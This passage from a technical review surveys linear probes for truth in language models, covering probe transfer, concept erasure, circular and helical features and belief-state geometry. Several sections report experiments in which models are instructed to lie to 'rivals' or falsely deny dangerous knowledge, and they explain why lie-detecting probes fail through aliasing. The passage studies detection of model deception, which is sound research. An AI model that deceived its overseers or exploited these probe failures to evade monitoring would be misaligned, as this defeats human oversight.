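cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which measures how much each pair of entries varies together. Suppose w_A = (1, 3), w_B = (1, −3), and the activations have two uncorrelated entries with variances of 100 and 1. The ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so the probes seem to point in nearly opposite directions. The weighted cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or about 0.83, because both probes' scores depend mainly on the first entry.

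Across all pairs of training and test domains, the weighted cosine predicted the AUROC of the transferred probe with an R² of 0.98 (1 is a perfect linear fit), compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, the R² for the weighted cosine never fell below 0.95, while the R² for the ordinary cosine fell as low as 0.01.

The close fit is less surprising once the formula is written in terms of scores. The term w_Aᵀ Σ w_B is the covariance of the two probes' scores on the test data, so the weighted cosine is the correlation between those scores. If probe B was fitted on the test domain and is nearly perfect there, a probe A whose scores closely follow B's must also do well. Fitting B requires labels from the test domain, so the weighted cosine can explain a failure but can't predict one on a kind of lie that nobody has labelled. The main lesson is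 that ordinary cosines near zero are weak evidence that models encode truth separately for each task, although some earlier studies used them to support that conclusion.

### Erasing a direction

If one linear probe can work across all domains, there might be only one truth direction, and every other probe might be a noisy estimate of it. Concept erasure tests this by removing a direction and checking what a new probe can still find.

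Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) fits a linear probe with weights w and replaces every activation h with

h′ = h − [(w·h)/(w·w)] w

The new activation has no component along w, so the old probe gives every statement the same score. INLP then fits another probe to the new activations and repeats the process. Each step disables only the probe it has just fitted. In the negation example, erasing the direction (2, 4) moves both affirmative statements to (0, 0), where no probe, linear or nonlinear, can tell them apart. The negated statements move to (1.6, −0.8) and (−1.6, 0.8), where a linear probe can still separate them.

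Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) gives a stronger guarantee in a single step. It makes the average activation of the true statements equal to that of the false ones while changing the activations as little as possible. Every linear probe then has the same average score for both classes. With a convex loss, such as that of logistic regression, varying the scores around a shared average cannot lower the loss, so no linear probe can do better than one that gives every statement the same score. The guarantee applies only to linear probes and to the data used to fit LEACE. In the square arrangement, the averages are already equal, so LEACE would change nothing and a nonlinear probe could still separate true statements from false ones.

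Ying and colleagues used INLP in two stages. In the first, they extracted and removed directions that worked across all domains, then those shared by smaller groups of domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading. In the second stage, they ran INLP separately on each domain and found directions that were accurate there but close to chance elsewhere. When they used LEACE to erase one kind of truth, newly fitted probes for the other kinds still worked perfectly on their own data, but now transferred to some domains and failed completely on others. Truth in this model therefore involves many partly overlapping directions, some general and some specific.

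The general directions are good for detection but not for steering. Ying and colleagues tested steering on 1,024 factual questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. They added each direction in Llama-8B and recorded the change in log P(correct) − log P(incorrect). Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small and mostly changed the model's confidence in answers it already favoured. The researchers suspect the general direction lowered the difference because it mixes facts with sycophancy, since the direction specific to sycophancy lowered it even more.

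### When the truth and the answer coincide

A probe can fail badly even if its training data contain no errors and cover the right topic. In Jayabahu's secret-bit game, a probe fitted on conversations with allies ranked conversations with rivals almost perfectly backwards. With an ally, the model should answer with the true bit, so the truth and the answer are the same, as the correct answer and the model's output were in Alice's contexts. Fitting a probe for truth therefore uses the same activations and labels as fitting one for the answer, and produces the same probe.

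Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With a rival, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always opposite, so a probe with an AUROC of a for truth has an AUROC of exactly 1 − a for the prescribed answer. The AUROC of 0.006 for truth therefore means an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. Someone who saw only the first number might conclude that the model had erased or hidden the truth.

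Training on conversations with both allies and rivals makes the two labels differ. In the main comparison, a probe fitted this way reached an AUROC of 1.000 at the final layer for all ten combinations of model and training method. The mixed training set was about twice as large, so Jayabahu doesn't attribute the whole improvement to the better labels. The fix also needs labelled examples of the model lying, which a monitor may not have.

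The structure is the same as for negation, with the listener's role in place of "not". The true bit matches the prescribed answer for an ally and is its opposite for a rival, so a linear probe can't recover the bit from the answer and the role alone. The perfect score means the activations also encode the bit along its own direction. To check whether this was only a copy of the bit in the prompt, Jayabahu also tried prompts where the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. In Gemma-2-9B, under instructions to deceive rivals, the mixed probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a copied bit was readable by layer 4. The model lied to rivals less consistently in this version, so it isn't an exact repeat of the main experiment.

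Ordinary validation can't detect aliasing. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B different instructions for handling rivals and compared a probe refitted for each instruction with one fitted once and left unchanged. Under one instruction, both probes were 100% accurate on held-out conversations with allies, but on the same rival conversations, the refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the unchanged one 0.986.

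Aliasing also complicates experiments on instructed lying. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge statements either honestly or dishonestly. Within each condition, linear probes predicted the True or False answer the instructions required, with accuracy peaking around layer 14 in Llama and 21 in Gemma. Long and colleagues conclude that the factual signal survives the instruction to lie, but the required answer under that instruction is always the opposite of the truth, so reversing the sign of a probe for one gives a probe for the other. The experiment does show that a linear probe can separate true from false statements in each condition.

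Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to compare the average features under each instruction. In Llama, the features for honest and dishonest instructions diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16, while those for honest and neutral instructions stayed almost the same. A few features switched almost completely, including one at layer 16 that was active almost only under honest instructions and one at layer 32 that was active mainly under dishonest ones. This suggests that an instruction to lie moves activations into a different region, which would be enough to make a probe fitted on honest replies fail. Part of the shift may instead reflect the different wording of the instructions.

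### Several directions for one concept

Other experiments have looked for several truth directions for simple factual statements. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) searched for a truth cone, which is the set of all combinations of k perpendicular directions with non-negative weights. Adding any direction in the cone should make the model answer "Yes" to a false statement, and removing it should make the model answer "No" to a true one. The search also penalised changes to the model's replies to unrelated requests.

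The table shows how often removing a direction made a correct answer wrong, averaged over random directions from each cone.

| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6% | 45.1% | 67.2% | 78.9% | 65.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
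| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 43.1% | 27.1% |

The larger models apparently have at least five perpendicular directions that can change their answers, while the smallest has about two. Yu and colleagues also report that only the first direction in each cone overlapped with the mean-difference direction. In Gemma-2-9B, its cosine with the mean-difference direction was between 0.12 and 0.23, while the cosines for the others were around 10⁻⁹. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.01 or 0.02, so values this small probably come from the search procedure rather than the model.

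The cones may not represent truth, either. In this experiment, the correct answer is always "Yes" for a true statement and "No" for a false one, so a direction that controls agreement would pass the same test. Changing the answer words to "true" and "false" made little difference, which suggests that the directions aren't tied to particular words, but they could still control a general tendency to affirm. Even if all five directions represent truth, a cone is part of a linear space, and Yu and colleagues note that their results do not prove that truth has a nonlinear representation.

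Another argument for several directions comes from statements that the model cannot know to be true or false. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) wrote statements of this kind about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Standard two-way probes often classified them confidently as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad instead trained three linear probes for each of 16 models: one to separate true statements from all others, one for false statements and one for "neither".

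The directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, so the three classes did not lie along one line with "neither" in the middle. The effective rank of the two directions averaged 1.93, where 2 is the maximum and a value close to 1 means they share an axis. However, the invented names were also unfamiliar, so the additional direction could reflect whether the model recognises the words rather than whether the statement has a truth value.

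In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) partly separated these possibilities by adding statements about well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". They relabelled either the fictional or the invented statements as true, retrained a linear probe and counted how many genuinely true statements it stopped classifying as true. Across 21 models, the median share of such statements was below 2% for cities, 4% for medical facts and 8% for word definitions, so the boundary between true and false was quite stable when the definition of "true" changed. Relabelling the invented statements often made the probe misclassify more true statements than relabelling the fictional ones did, though this varied by topic.

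The models' answers were much less stable. When Dies and colleagues put 100 invented statements about cities in the prompt, the models stopped classifying about half of the true statements as true. With fictional statements, the figure was 27%. These results are not directly comparable with those of the relabelling test, because relabelling changes only the probe, while a longer prompt changes the activations.

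Even on a single set of facts, the choice of direction affects the score. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a study of small models, a direction calculated without training a classifier had an AUROC of 0.938, while a linear probe on the same activations reached 0.989. Both methods use weighted sums of the activations, so the gap is not evidence of curvature.

### How far better data can go

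Training on more varied examples is the obvious remedy for all these failures. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) offers some support for it. According to Ying and colleagues' summary, probes fitted on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on new ones, whereas probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly between tasks.

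Varied training data alone doesn't always help. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on conversations containing fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested them on four other kinds of deception. Training on all three together never gave the best result. On Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. It scored about 0.14 when the model falsely denied having dangerous knowledge. Separating truth from polarity, as Bürger and his co-authors recommend, raised the average only to 0.48, and a probe that could also use products of pairs of activation entries did worse, at 0.42.

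Moustafa and colleagues also fitted a separate linear probe within each test dataset. These probes averaged 0.93, including about 0.95 on the false denials. The comparison with the transferred probes isn't exact, because these probes read the activations at the end of a follow-up question about whether the last reply was deceptive. Still, a linear probe could detect these lies when trained on relevant labels. The original training set lacked the right examples, and a more flexible boundary did not make up for that.

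Most of the failures on negation, sycophancy and lies to rivals therefore disappear when a linear probe is trained on data that separate truth from whatever usually accompanies it. Other failures require more directions, but the solution is still linear. Some encodings could still be curved, because Ying and colleagues and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad looked only for linear ones. But a linear probe's failure to transfer doesn't establish curvature. To do that, researchers would need a linear probe that still fails after training on all the relevant contexts, and a nonlinear probe that succeeds on the same activations and on new data.

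## Which features need more than one direction?

The circle of weekdays is one of several exceptions to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. Some language models lay out numbers along a spiral, and small recurrent networks have learned to store several items along the same direction at different magnitudes. These exceptions don't settle how models encode truth, because a day or a number has many possible values in a fixed order, while a truth label usually has two.

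### The days of the week

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circular representations of the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, and of the days and months in Mistral 7B. On an idealised circle, a day at angle θ has coordinates (cos θ, sin θ).

| Day | Angle θ | cos θ | sin θ |
|---|---|---|---|
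| Monday | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 51° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 103° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 154° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 206° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 257° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 309° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The circle lies in a plane within the higher-dimensional activation space, so a linear map with two outputs recovers both coordinates. But no single direction puts the days in order from Monday to Sunday, because the score along any direction rises around one half of the circle and falls around the other. Along the first coordinate, for example, Tuesday and Sunday have the same score, as do Wednesday and Saturday.

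One direction and a cutoff are enough to answer many yes-no questions about the day, such as "Is it Wednesday?" or "Is it the weekend?", because a straight line can separate any run of neighbouring days on the circle from the rest. They are not enough for "Is it Monday, Wednesday or Friday?", because those days are not next to each other.

Engels and colleagues agree that the circular features they found are linear in the sense that each lies in a flat, low-dimensional subspace, and dispute only the claim that one dimension is enough to represent them.

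### When a feature cannot be split

A feature with two coordinates might just be two one-dimensional features side by side. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into parts a and b that meet either of two conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent, so knowing a tells you nothing about b. Latitude and longitude might come close to this.
- The inputs fall into two groups that never overlap, and b is always zero for one of the groups. Separate on-off features for breeds of dog would fit this description.

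A continuous circle meets neither condition. Its first coordinate determines the second except for its sign, so the two are not independent, and a straight line touches the circle in at most two points, so b is almost never zero. Seven separate points are a less clear case, because a line through Tuesday and Sunday contains two of the seven. In practice, Engels and colleagues used graded scores for both conditions. One measures how much information the two parts share at the rotation where they share least. The other is the largest fraction of points that fits inside a narrow band.

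Engels and colleagues also searched for such features without deciding in advance what to look for. They took a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2, grouped the features that point in similar directions, and ranked 1,000 groups by the two scores. The groups for days, months and years came 9th, 28th and 15th. They found few other groups they could interpret, and they couldn't tell whether such features are rare or their method had missed some.

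### Do models use the circle?

To test this, Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday prompts and 125 of 144 month prompts correctly. The researchers fitted a linear map from the activation at the starting day to the circle, then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this affected the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday prompts correctly, which is about chance level.

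The intervention shows that Mistral reads the starting day from the circle, but not that it adds two days by moving around the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B finds the month six months after August by treating August as 8, computing 6 + 8 = 14, and then converting 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from a month question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model output the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time. It never output a month. The model computes the sum at layer 18, but a circle for the answer appears at the last token only around layers 22 to 25.

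The same experiment revealed a small case of latent knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B gets some month questions wrong, such as "twenty months after October". For questions like these, the copied activation produced the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of trials. The model had often done the addition correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

The circle may not be continuous, either. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifts it towards Tuesday, suggesting that the angle also encoded the time of day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B with clock times, but they were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of a similar size. Moving the activation up to halfway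 towards the next day changed the time the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along the direction that separates late from early, outside the plane of the circle, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, reported evidence for continuity. They fitted smooth curves through the average activations for weekdays, months, letters and ages. Moving along a curve shifted the model's answer through neighbouring values in order, whereas moving in a straight line made it jump between non-neighbouring values. But they intervened at layer 28 of 32, close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation around the weekday circle at layer 2 instead, the output changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly between days.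 They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a circle. A smooth curve through a few averages is therefore weak evidence that the points between them represent anything in the model.

### Numbers on a spiral

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a generalised helix, or spiral. The activation for a number a contains a component proportional to a, together with the pair

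cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

for each of several periods T, such as 2, 5, 10 and 100. As a grows, the first component increases steadily while each pair goes around its own circle.

The circles complement each other because numbers that are close together on one can be far apart on another. In an example from Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator*, 16, 17 and 18 are spaced only 3.6° apart on the circle with period 100, but 17 is opposite both 16 and 18 on the circle with period 2.

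Removing the helix from the activations damaged addition about as much as removing the activations entirely, so the models use the helix to add. According to *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, the helix is an incomplete description of how they store numbers. On integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, it explained the models' behaviour less well than a baseline built from principal components. Lee and colleagues also list a spiral for the periodic table in LLaMA3-70B.

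A linear probe can still read some features from activations that lie on a spiral. The steady component orders the numbers by size, and the cosine with period 2 is +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, so the probe can read size along one direction and parity along another.

### Two items at different scales

A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a single running vector as its memory. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained these networks to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. The smallest networks used the same directions for every position and distinguished the positions by magnitude. The researchers call this an onion representation because a decoder has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

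Their simplified model stores each token at 0.4 times the scale of the previous one. Suppose the memory is a single number, with token A counting as +1 and token B as −1. After two tokens, the memory is h = x₁ + 0.4x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the values of the first and second tokens.

| Sequence | Memory h | After subtracting the first item |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| A, B | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| B, A | −0.6 | 0.4 |
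| B, B | −1.4 | −0.4 |

The sign of h gives the first item. No single cutoff on h gives the second, because its value runs B, A, B, A as h increases. A decoder has to identify the first item, subtract it and take the sign of what remains. The trained networks do this as they generate the sequence. Each token they output comes back as input, and they remove it from memory before producing the next one.

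For networks with 64 entries in memory, a linear probe decoded the sequences with 1% accuracy, a small neural network with 4%, and a probe designed to remove one item at a time with 97%. Using a more flexible classifier therefore helped far less than knowing how the networks encoded the sequences.

These codes appeared only under particular conditions. A linear probe was 99% accurate on networks with 1,024 entries. It also reached 89% on 64-entry networks that never received their own outputs as input and so couldn't remove each item after producing it. Csordás and colleagues didn't test transformers, but they suggest that large language models might face similar pressure to save space, since these models have to fit an enormous number of features into a relatively small residual stream.

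### Linear storage and linear access

The formulas that Garg and colleagues use show why a model can store a feature linearly without making it linearly readable. With linear storage, the activation is

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m

where z_i is the value of feature i and a_i is a fixed vector for that feature. Linear access to feature i requires a probe vector b_i that makes b_i·h approximately equal to z_i. Substituting the first formula into the second gives

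b_i·h = z_i(b_i·a_i) + the sum over all other features j of z_j(b_i·a_j)

The sum is interference from the other features. Linear access works if b_i·a_i is close to 1 and the interference stays small.

The storage vectors don't have to be at right angles to each other. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with features for "cat" and "happy". If the storage vectors are (1, 0) for "cat" and (0.6, 0.8) for "happy", the probes (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) recover both features exactly, because each probe is at right angles to the other feature's storage vector.

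The onion example has linear storage without full linear access. Its memory is a weighted sum of the two items, with weights 1 and 0.4, but any linear probe for the second item responds more strongly to the first. A model can also store a value nonlinearly and still allow linear access. If it stores z as the activation (z, z²), the activations lie on a parabola, but a linear probe can read z exactly from the first entry. Garg and colleagues leave open the general question of when nonlinear storage allows linear access.

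They also show that their lower bound on the number of entries needed for linear access holds when every feature is either on or off and the probe only has to put it on the correct side of a cutoff. The bound still holds with an added constant and an activation function that always increases.

### What the exceptions imply for truth

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) offers a theory of why a feature might form a curve or surface. The theory applies to features with continuous, possibly multidimensional values, and in it the shortest path between two points along the curve or surface reflects how closely related their values are. That makes sense for dates and numbers, since some are closer together than others. A binary label has only two values, and a straight line can always join the centres of two clusters. Lee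 and colleagues' table of cases lists truthfulness among the linear representations, while the curved and magnitude-based ones mostly involve positions, dates, numbers and chemical elements.

A linear probe can fail even on a binary feature. In the onion example, the second item has only two values, but the probe fails because the first item dominates the memory. A model could in principle store its planned answer and the truth in the same way, with the planned answer at full scale and the truth at 0.4 of that scale on the same direction. A probe would read the planned answer perfectly but the truth badly, and refitting it on honest and dishonest replies wouldn't help. Jayabahu's secret-bit game is evidence against this, at least in that setting, because refitting did recover the true bit.

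Some indirect evidence for nonlinear encoding comes from a study of behaviours that are more like honesty than like dates. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) examines why adding a single direction to the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat controls some of 36 behaviours reliably but not others. Steering worked better when the differences between positive and negative examples pointed the same way, and when the two groups were well separated along the direction. Braun suggests that the unreliable behaviours have nonlinear representations, but a behaviour that depends on different linear directions in different contexts would produce the same pattern.

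Whether a model encodes a fact linearly may also depend on how common the fact is. Lee and colleagues cite a study that found linear encodings for relations whose terms often occur together in training text, such as country and capital, but not for rarer ones, such as company and chief executive. Many truth probes use familiar facts about cities, so they may not work as well on obscure ones.

The circles and spirals therefore show that models can use curved representations, but they don't show that models represent truth this way. A model's confidence in a statement is more likely to have a curved representation than the true-or-false label, because confidence varies by degrees. But doubt need not follow a curve. When prompts hedged between two days, Gupta and colleagues found that activations moved inwards along the line from one day to the circle's centre, rather than around the circle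 towards the other day. For days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the circle's radius when the odds were even. Other researchers have reported curved surfaces for beliefs about continuous quantities.

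## How are a model's degrees of belief laid out in its activations?

A degree of belief is a probability, and a belief state is the set of probabilities a model assigns to all the possibilities. The model revises this set as it reads. Researchers usually study belief states with artificial text, because it lets them calculate the correct probabilities after every token and look for them in the activations. They have found fractals and smooth curves, most of which linear probes can read.

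### Updating a belief over three hidden states

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unobserved states and emits a visible token at each step. One of their processes, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step it stays in the same state 90% of the time and moves to each of the other two 5% of the time. State 1 then emits A 85% of the time, and B and C 7.5% of the time each. State 2 mostly emits B and state 3 mostly emits C, with the same probabilities.

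An observer who knows these rules but sees only the tokens can use Bayes' rule to work out the probability of each hidden state. Before any token appears, each state has a probability of 1/3. If the first token is A, the probabilities become 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. The table shows how they change if the next token is B.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after the first token, A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
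| Belief after allowing for a move | 0.773 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Chance that the state emits B | 0.075 | 0.850 | 0.075 |
| Product of the two rows above | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.009 |
| Updated belief (product ÷ 0.163) | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

The division makes the three probabilities add up to 1. In general, the update is

η′ = ηT_x / (sum of the entries of ηT_x)

where η is the old belief, written as a row of probabilities, and x is the new token. The entry of the matrix T_x in row i and column j is the probability that the process moves from state i to state j and emits x.

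Because the three probabilities add up to 1, every belief is a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and the centre for equal probabilities. Each token maps the triangle to a smaller, distorted copy inside it, and the next token makes copies of those copies. After many tokens, the reachable points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

The transformer had four layers and a residual stream of 64 entries, and its only input was the tokens. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map, Wh + c, from its activations h to the correct beliefs, and the plotted results formed the fractal. The fractal sharpened gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each activation was paired with the wrong one, the map sent every point to the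 centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of the fitting.

A linear map can recover this shape because the model encodes each belief in a simple way. The shape is intricate because the set of beliefs that can arise is intricate. The map is three linear probes, one for each probability.

A second process emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but it is needed to predict the third. Distances between the belief states recovered from the transformer matched distances between the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but matched distances between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The activations therefore contain more information than the next prediction requires. Shai and colleagues found the whole structure only when they joined the activations from all layers into one vector,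 so a probe on one layer can fail even when a linear probe on all of them would succeed.

Solving the task also doesn't require a linear encoding. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves it perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so the linear code is a product of training.

### How attention builds a different fractal first

Bayes' rule updates beliefs one token at a time, with each update starting from the last, whereas attention combines information from all the earlier tokens at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) studies how one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 compute beliefs despite this difference.

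They found that attention starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each token:

result = π + sum over tokens of (1 − 3x)ⁿ · (b − π)

Here π is the starting belief (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), b is the belief the token would justify if it were the only one seen, and n is how many steps ago it appeared. The number x is the probability of moving to each of the other states. With x = 0.05, the current token has weight 1, the one before it 0.85, and the one before that about 0.72. Older tokens count for less because the hidden state has had more chances to change.

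For the sequence A, B from the table, the formula gives (0.51, 0.63, −0.14), but the correct belief is (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). The negative number cannot be a probability. It appears because the formula adds up the evidence from each token as if the others were absent, and so never rescales the total as Bayes' rule does.

Over all sequences, these sums form a fractal that looks quite different from the correct one. Piotrowski and colleagues found this fractal in the residual stream just after attention. The feed-forward block then stretched and compressed it into the correct shape. The formula fitted best when each state emitted its favourite token between 20% and 60% of the time.

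It also predicted when one attention head, a unit that computes its own set of attention weights, would not be enough. If x is greater than 1/3, 1 − 3x is negative, so the required weights alternate between positive and negative, but attention weights cannot be negative. Networks with one head learned an incomplete version of the triangle, while those with two heads learned the correct one by using the second head for the negative terms.

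This is a concrete reason why probe performance would depend on depth. The step from the first fractal to the second is nonlinear, so a linear probe placed between attention and the feed-forward block can recover the correct beliefs only approximately. A linear probe placed a few operations later works well. As with negated statements, a nonlinear probe on the earlier activations would partly be performing computation that the network has not yet done.

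### From small transformers to language models

These small transformers, trained on sequences of only two or three different symbols, might have little in common with a language model. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested six open language models on sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov processes, most of them newly invented. Without further training, the models had to infer each process from the prompt. At the best layer, linear probes recovered the belief states with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the model and process.

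Some of that fit comes from simpler information. When Balcells and colleagues used sequences in which each letter depended on at most the one before it, probes still recovered a surprisingly large part of the beliefs calculated from recent letters. For most processes the full sequences gave a better fit, and the difference roughly matched the theory.

Balcells and colleagues also replaced the belief encoded at the last ten positions with a different one. The model's predictions moved towards those implied by the new belief, especially when the researchers made the change in the final third of the layers. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect. But a belief state includes the probabilities for the next token, and the researchers could not establish whether the rest of the state influences later predictions.

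Natural text is harder to test because nobody knows its hidden states. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) therefore generated text with a known hidden state. Gemma-2-2B wrote ordinary text while a program pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and at each token the program had a 5% chance of switching to a neighbouring one. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter transformer on the text alone.

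A linear probe on the new model recovered the correct beliefs about the active direction with an R² of 0.49, but a linear probe on a model whose training text switched between the same directions at random reached 0.41. Most of the fit therefore comes from the model recognising each direction's effect on the text, and only the remaining 0.08 comes from knowledge of the ring.

Jerpelea also distinguishes the layout of beliefs from the layout of the things believed. Each belief is a set of eight probabilities, one for each state, but the states also have their own average activations. In the model trained on the ring, these averages partly traced a circle in the right order. Of the 2,520 possible orders, the true one fitted best. The circle of weekdays is also a layout of the things believed, so it doesn't show how a model represents being unsure what day it is.

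### Numbers from a bell curve

*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) studied beliefs about continuous quantities. Llama-3.2-1B was given lists of numbers, such as "533,460,689,432,501", drawn at random from a normal distribution (a bell curve), for example one with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 100. The model has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so its next-token probabilities directly give its predicted distribution for the next number.

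After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions closely matched the true distribution. A sample of 100 numbers with this much spread does not yet look like a bell curve, so Sarfati and colleagues suggest that the model is biased towards predicting one.

They then collected activations at the commas, where the model predicts the next number. One set of lists varied the mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, with the standard deviation fixed at 100. Another varied the standard deviation from 20 to 200, with the mean fixed at 500. The activations for each set formed a smooth, strongly bent curve, and the two curves were at right angles. Other models from the Llama, LFM and OLMo families showed similar curves.

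The shifts in activation caused by changing the mean and changing the spread did not simply add. When Sarfati and colleagues summed the two shifts, the predicted positions did not match the actual activations for lists in which both had changed.

Even a model that stored every probability linearly would produce a curve, because bell curves with different means follow a bent path through the space of all probability distributions. For example, averaging a bell curve centred on 300 with one centred on 700 gives a distribution with two humps, not a bell curve centred on 500. Bent curves alone therefore do not show that the model encodes probabilities nonlinearly.

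### A family of linear probes

Sarfati and colleagues fitted a linear probe to read the mean from the activations, with a separate set of weights for each of nine means from 300 to 700. The probe predicts the mean whose weights give the highest score. On held-out activations, its accuracy rose from 0.87 at layer 0 to 0.99 at layer 15, the last layer, compared with about 0.11 for guessing.

The nine sets of weights were closely related. Those for neighbouring means pointed in similar directions, and the researchers could estimate the weights for 350 by interpolating between those for 300 and 400. They call such a family a linear field probe. Its score is

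score(h, μ) = w(μ)·h

where the weights w(μ) change smoothly with the mean μ. For any one mean, this is an ordinary linear probe.

Individual probes worked only locally. A probe fitted at layer 0 to distinguish means of 300 and 350 did worse on 350 and 400, and worse still on pairs further along the curve. This can happen even when the family of probes as a whole works perfectly. As an invented example, suppose that the activations for five means are evenly spaced on a half circle, and that the probe for each mean uses that mean's activation as its weights.

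| Mean | Activation | Score from the probe for 400 | Score from a probe separating 300 from 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | (1, 0) | 0.71 | −0.29 |
| 400 | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| 500 | (0, 1) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 600 | (−0.71, 0.71) | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| 700 | (−1, 0) | −0.71 | 0.29 |

The probe for 400 gives its highest score to 400, and each of the other four probes also scores its own mean highest, so together they classify every activation correctly. The last column shows the scores from a mean-difference probe for 300 and 400. This probe also ranks 500 above 400, but because the curve turns and the probe's direction is fixed, it can't distinguish 500 from 600 and ranks 700 below 600.

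In this example, a single direction also works everywhere, since the first entry falls steadily from 1 to −1 as the mean rises. A probe fitted on the whole range would find it. As with the spiral of numbers, a complicated shape can still be linearly readable. In Llama-3.2-1B, too, the weights of the nine probes varied mostly along a few directions, even though the activations were strongly curved.

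### A sudden change

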